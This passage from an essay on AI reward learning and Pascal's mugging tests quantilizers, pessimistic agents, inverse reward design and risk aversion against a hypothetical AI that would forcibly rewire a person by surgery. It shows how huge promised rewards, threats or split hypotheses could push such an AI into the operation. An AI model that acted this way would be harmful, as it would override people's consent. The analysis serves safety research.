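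### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, keep expected value but deny that it favours paying the mugger. In their dialogue, Pascal first lowers the probability in proportion to the number of happy days offered. The mugger then introduces his boss, who has arranged for 2^x others to match any promise of x days, which makes the expected value infinite. Pascal could choose a probability that falls exponentially, but he admits that his only reason would be to keep his wallet.

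A stranger then suggests a different defence. If Pascal refuses, somebody else in the alley might reward him for refusing with as many days of happiness as the mugger promised. This is absurd, but Pascal has no reason to think it less likely than the mugger's story. For every improbable reward for paying, he can find an equally improbable and equally large reward for not paying, and the two cancel. Hiller and Hasan think the mugging seems persuasive because the mugger draws attention only to the reward for paying.

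Hiller and Hasan's rule does not discount a possibility because it is improbable. A single car journey has a tiny chance of doing serious harm through climate change and a still smaller chance of doing good. Because these chances are not symmetrical, the driver has to count them. Hiller and Hasan accept that if the total really did favour paying the mugger, Pascal should perhaps pay. They point out, though, that the offer is evidence against the mugger, since someone with magic powers would probably not need Pascal's money. This argument does not help with the surgery, because nobody is making the AI an offer.

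We can try to cancel the twisted reward with a mirror hypothesis, under which the same surgery is worth −2 billion. If each hypothesis has a probability of one in a million, the expected value of surgery is about 2,000 − 2,000 − 1,000 = −1,000, and the AI leaves the person alone. The mirror hypothesis is not especially strange, since some people would regard being rewired as worse than death. A person's refusal of surgery would also fit the mirror hypothesis at least as well as the twisted reward.

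However, the balance has to be very precise. If the mirror hypothesis is only 0.1 per cent less probable than the twisted reward, the difference is one in a billion, which is enough to make the AI operate once Ω exceeds about 1.1 trillion. Hiller and Hasan would say that Pascal has no grounds for believing in such a difference. But an AI's probabilities are numbers in a program, and the AI will act on a small difference between them even if it is an accident of programming.

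The reply is weakest when the AI itself selects R_MAX. Pascal considers only the offer he receives, whereas the AI can search many possible operations for the one with the most favourable imbalance. Suppose it considers 20 operations with enormous stakes, and each imbalance is independently as likely to favour surgery as to oppose it. The chance that none favours surgery is about one in a million. Cancellation would protect the person if the designers gave every twisted reward an exact mirror with the same probability, but if they left out even one mirror, the AI would have a reason to choose the corresponding operation.

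### Ruling the hypothesis out

Designers could exclude the twisted reward with a normative assumption, for example that no one's reward function changes to match whatever an AI rewires them to pursue. This sets ε to zero, so the AI compares −1,000 with 100 and leaves the person alone however large Ω is. This approach has no threshold that designers could move by splitting hypotheses.

The drawback is that the AI can never learn that the assumption is wrong, which is why Armstrong rejected a zero ε. Suppose that researchers find a way to read wishes directly from the brain, and that each of four independent tests gives a result 1,000 times more likely under the twisted reward than under the standard one. An AI that began with ε at one in a trillion would now consider the two rewards about equally probable, because 10^−12 × 1,000⁴ = 1, while an AI that began with ε at zero would still give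 the twisted reward no probability.

Kosonen discusses a similar proposal for gambles with infinite expected value and calls it ad hoc. She argues that probabilities should respond to evidence, and that a belief's leading to bad decisions is not evidence against it. Beckstead and Thomas likewise consider it irrational to give zero probability to infinite outcomes that physicists and theologians take seriously.

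This objection has less force in reward learning. Whether a mugger has magic powers is a question of fact, but designers need a normative assumption anyway to choose between the twisted and standard rewards. "Being rewired does not make something good for you" is a reasonable candidate. It is harder to exclude every twisted reward without also excluding wishes that people really have, as in the case of the patient who recovers from depression.

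### Choosing without maximising

In 2016, Taylor proposed an agent called a quantilizer. Its designers supply a base distribution over actions, such as the actions that human assistants take. The agent ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution and chooses at random from those actions in proportion to their base probabilities. If q is 1 per cent, no action can be more than 100 times as likely as it was in the base distribution.

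Suppose there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that a human assistant would arrange the surgery. The surgery has the highest expected value, so it ranks first.

| Fraction kept (q) | Chance that the AI operates |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in a trillion |
| 1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.0001% | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | certain |

Raising Ω does not change any of these chances, because the surgery already ranks highest. Unlike discounting, the quantilizer also protects the irrational person, because human assistants hardly ever rewire people to cure their mistakes. Taylor proved that the quantilizer's expected amount of any harm, including harms the designers have not thought of, is at most 1/q times what the base distribution would cause.

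A quantilizer gives up most of the benefit of finding unusually good plans, and it is only as safe as its base distribution. If one assistant in 1,000 would arrange the surgery, a quantilizer with q at 1 per cent would do so a tenth of the time. Small chances also add up. If the chance were 1 in 10 billion per decision, an AI that made a billion such decisions would have about a 10 per cent chance of arranging the surgery at least once.

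Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed a pessimistic agent in 2020. It assigns a probability to each of many models of the world and the rewards it can expect. Starting with the most probable model, it adds models to a set until their total probability passes a threshold β. It then chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. It can also defer to a human mentor.

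If we apply this rule to the surgery with β at 99 per cent, the AI considers only the standard reward and leaves the person alone. If β is high enough to include the twisted reward, the worst score for surgery is still −1,000 and the score for leaving the person alone is still 100, because a huge promised reward doesn't change the minimum.

A huge threat can change a pessimistic AI's decision. Suppose the AI also gives a probability of one in a million to the earlier hypothesis, which assigns −1 trillion to leaving the person alone and 1 to operating. With β at 99 per cent, the AI would normally disregard this hypothesis. But if the designers split the standard reward into 20 million versions, the hypothesis is more probable than each version and enters the set early. The worst score for leaving the person alone is then −1 trillion, so the AI operates. Pessimism can therefore have the same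 splitting problem as a probability threshold.

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, uses a related form of caution. The robot treats the reward function its designers wrote as evidence of what they meant in the situations they had in mind. It then samples reward functions that fit this evidence, and its risk-averse planner chooses the plan with the best worst-case reward across the sample. If the designers never thought about lava, some of the sampled functions will penalise lava heavily, so the robot goes round it.

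If the AI sampled 1,000 reward functions, the twisted reward would appear in about one in 1,000 such samples, and even then the surgery would score no better than −1,000. The threat would appear equally often, and the AI would operate whenever it did. A larger sample makes the threat more likely to appear, and with a million draws, the chance that it appears at least once is about 63 per cent.

Another cautious rule subtracts two standard deviations from the average value, as the apprentice agent on the grid did to avoid the unknown tile. The twisted reward raises the average value of surgery by εΩ, or 2,000, but raises the standard deviation by about Ω√ε, or 2 million. The AI therefore leaves the person alone, and increasing Ω only strengthens that decision.

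Subtracting two standard deviations from the expected reward makes the AI much easier to threaten. An AI that maximises expected reward operates if the penalty for leaving the person alone exceeds about 1.1 billion. Under this rule, a penalty of about 550,000 is enough.

Some forms of risk aversion do not protect the person even from promises. Beckstead and Thomas consider a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which a risk function r changes the weight of each probability. If r(p) = p², a one-in-a-million chance counts as one in a trillion, and the AI operates only if Ω exceeds about 1.1 quadrillion. The threshold is higher, but some Ω will still exceed it as long as r(ε) is above zero and rewards have no upper limit.

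Worst-case rules also require the reward functions to share a zero point, which we cannot infer from behaviour. Suppose we subtract 10 billion from every value the twisted reward assigns. It then gives each option its lowest score, about −8 billion for surgery and −10 billion for leaving the person alone, so a worst-case planner that includes it will choose surgery.

Designers can fix this by scoring every option relative to leaving the person alone. The constant then disappears, and surgery has a worst-case score of −1,100, which comes from the standard reward. The threat cannot change this, because under the threat, surgery is better than leaving the person alone. As long as the standard reward is in the set, no promise or threat of any size makes the AI operate.

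The drawback is that a single hypothesis in the set is enough to rule out an action. The household AI could never throw out old letters while it considered even a remote possibility that they were keepsakes. The rule also wouldn't protect an irrational person from being rewired unless, under some hypothesis in the set, the person objected to it. Without such a hypothesis, making the person rational would be an improvement of 100 under every reward function the AI considered, so even the most cautious of these planners would do it.
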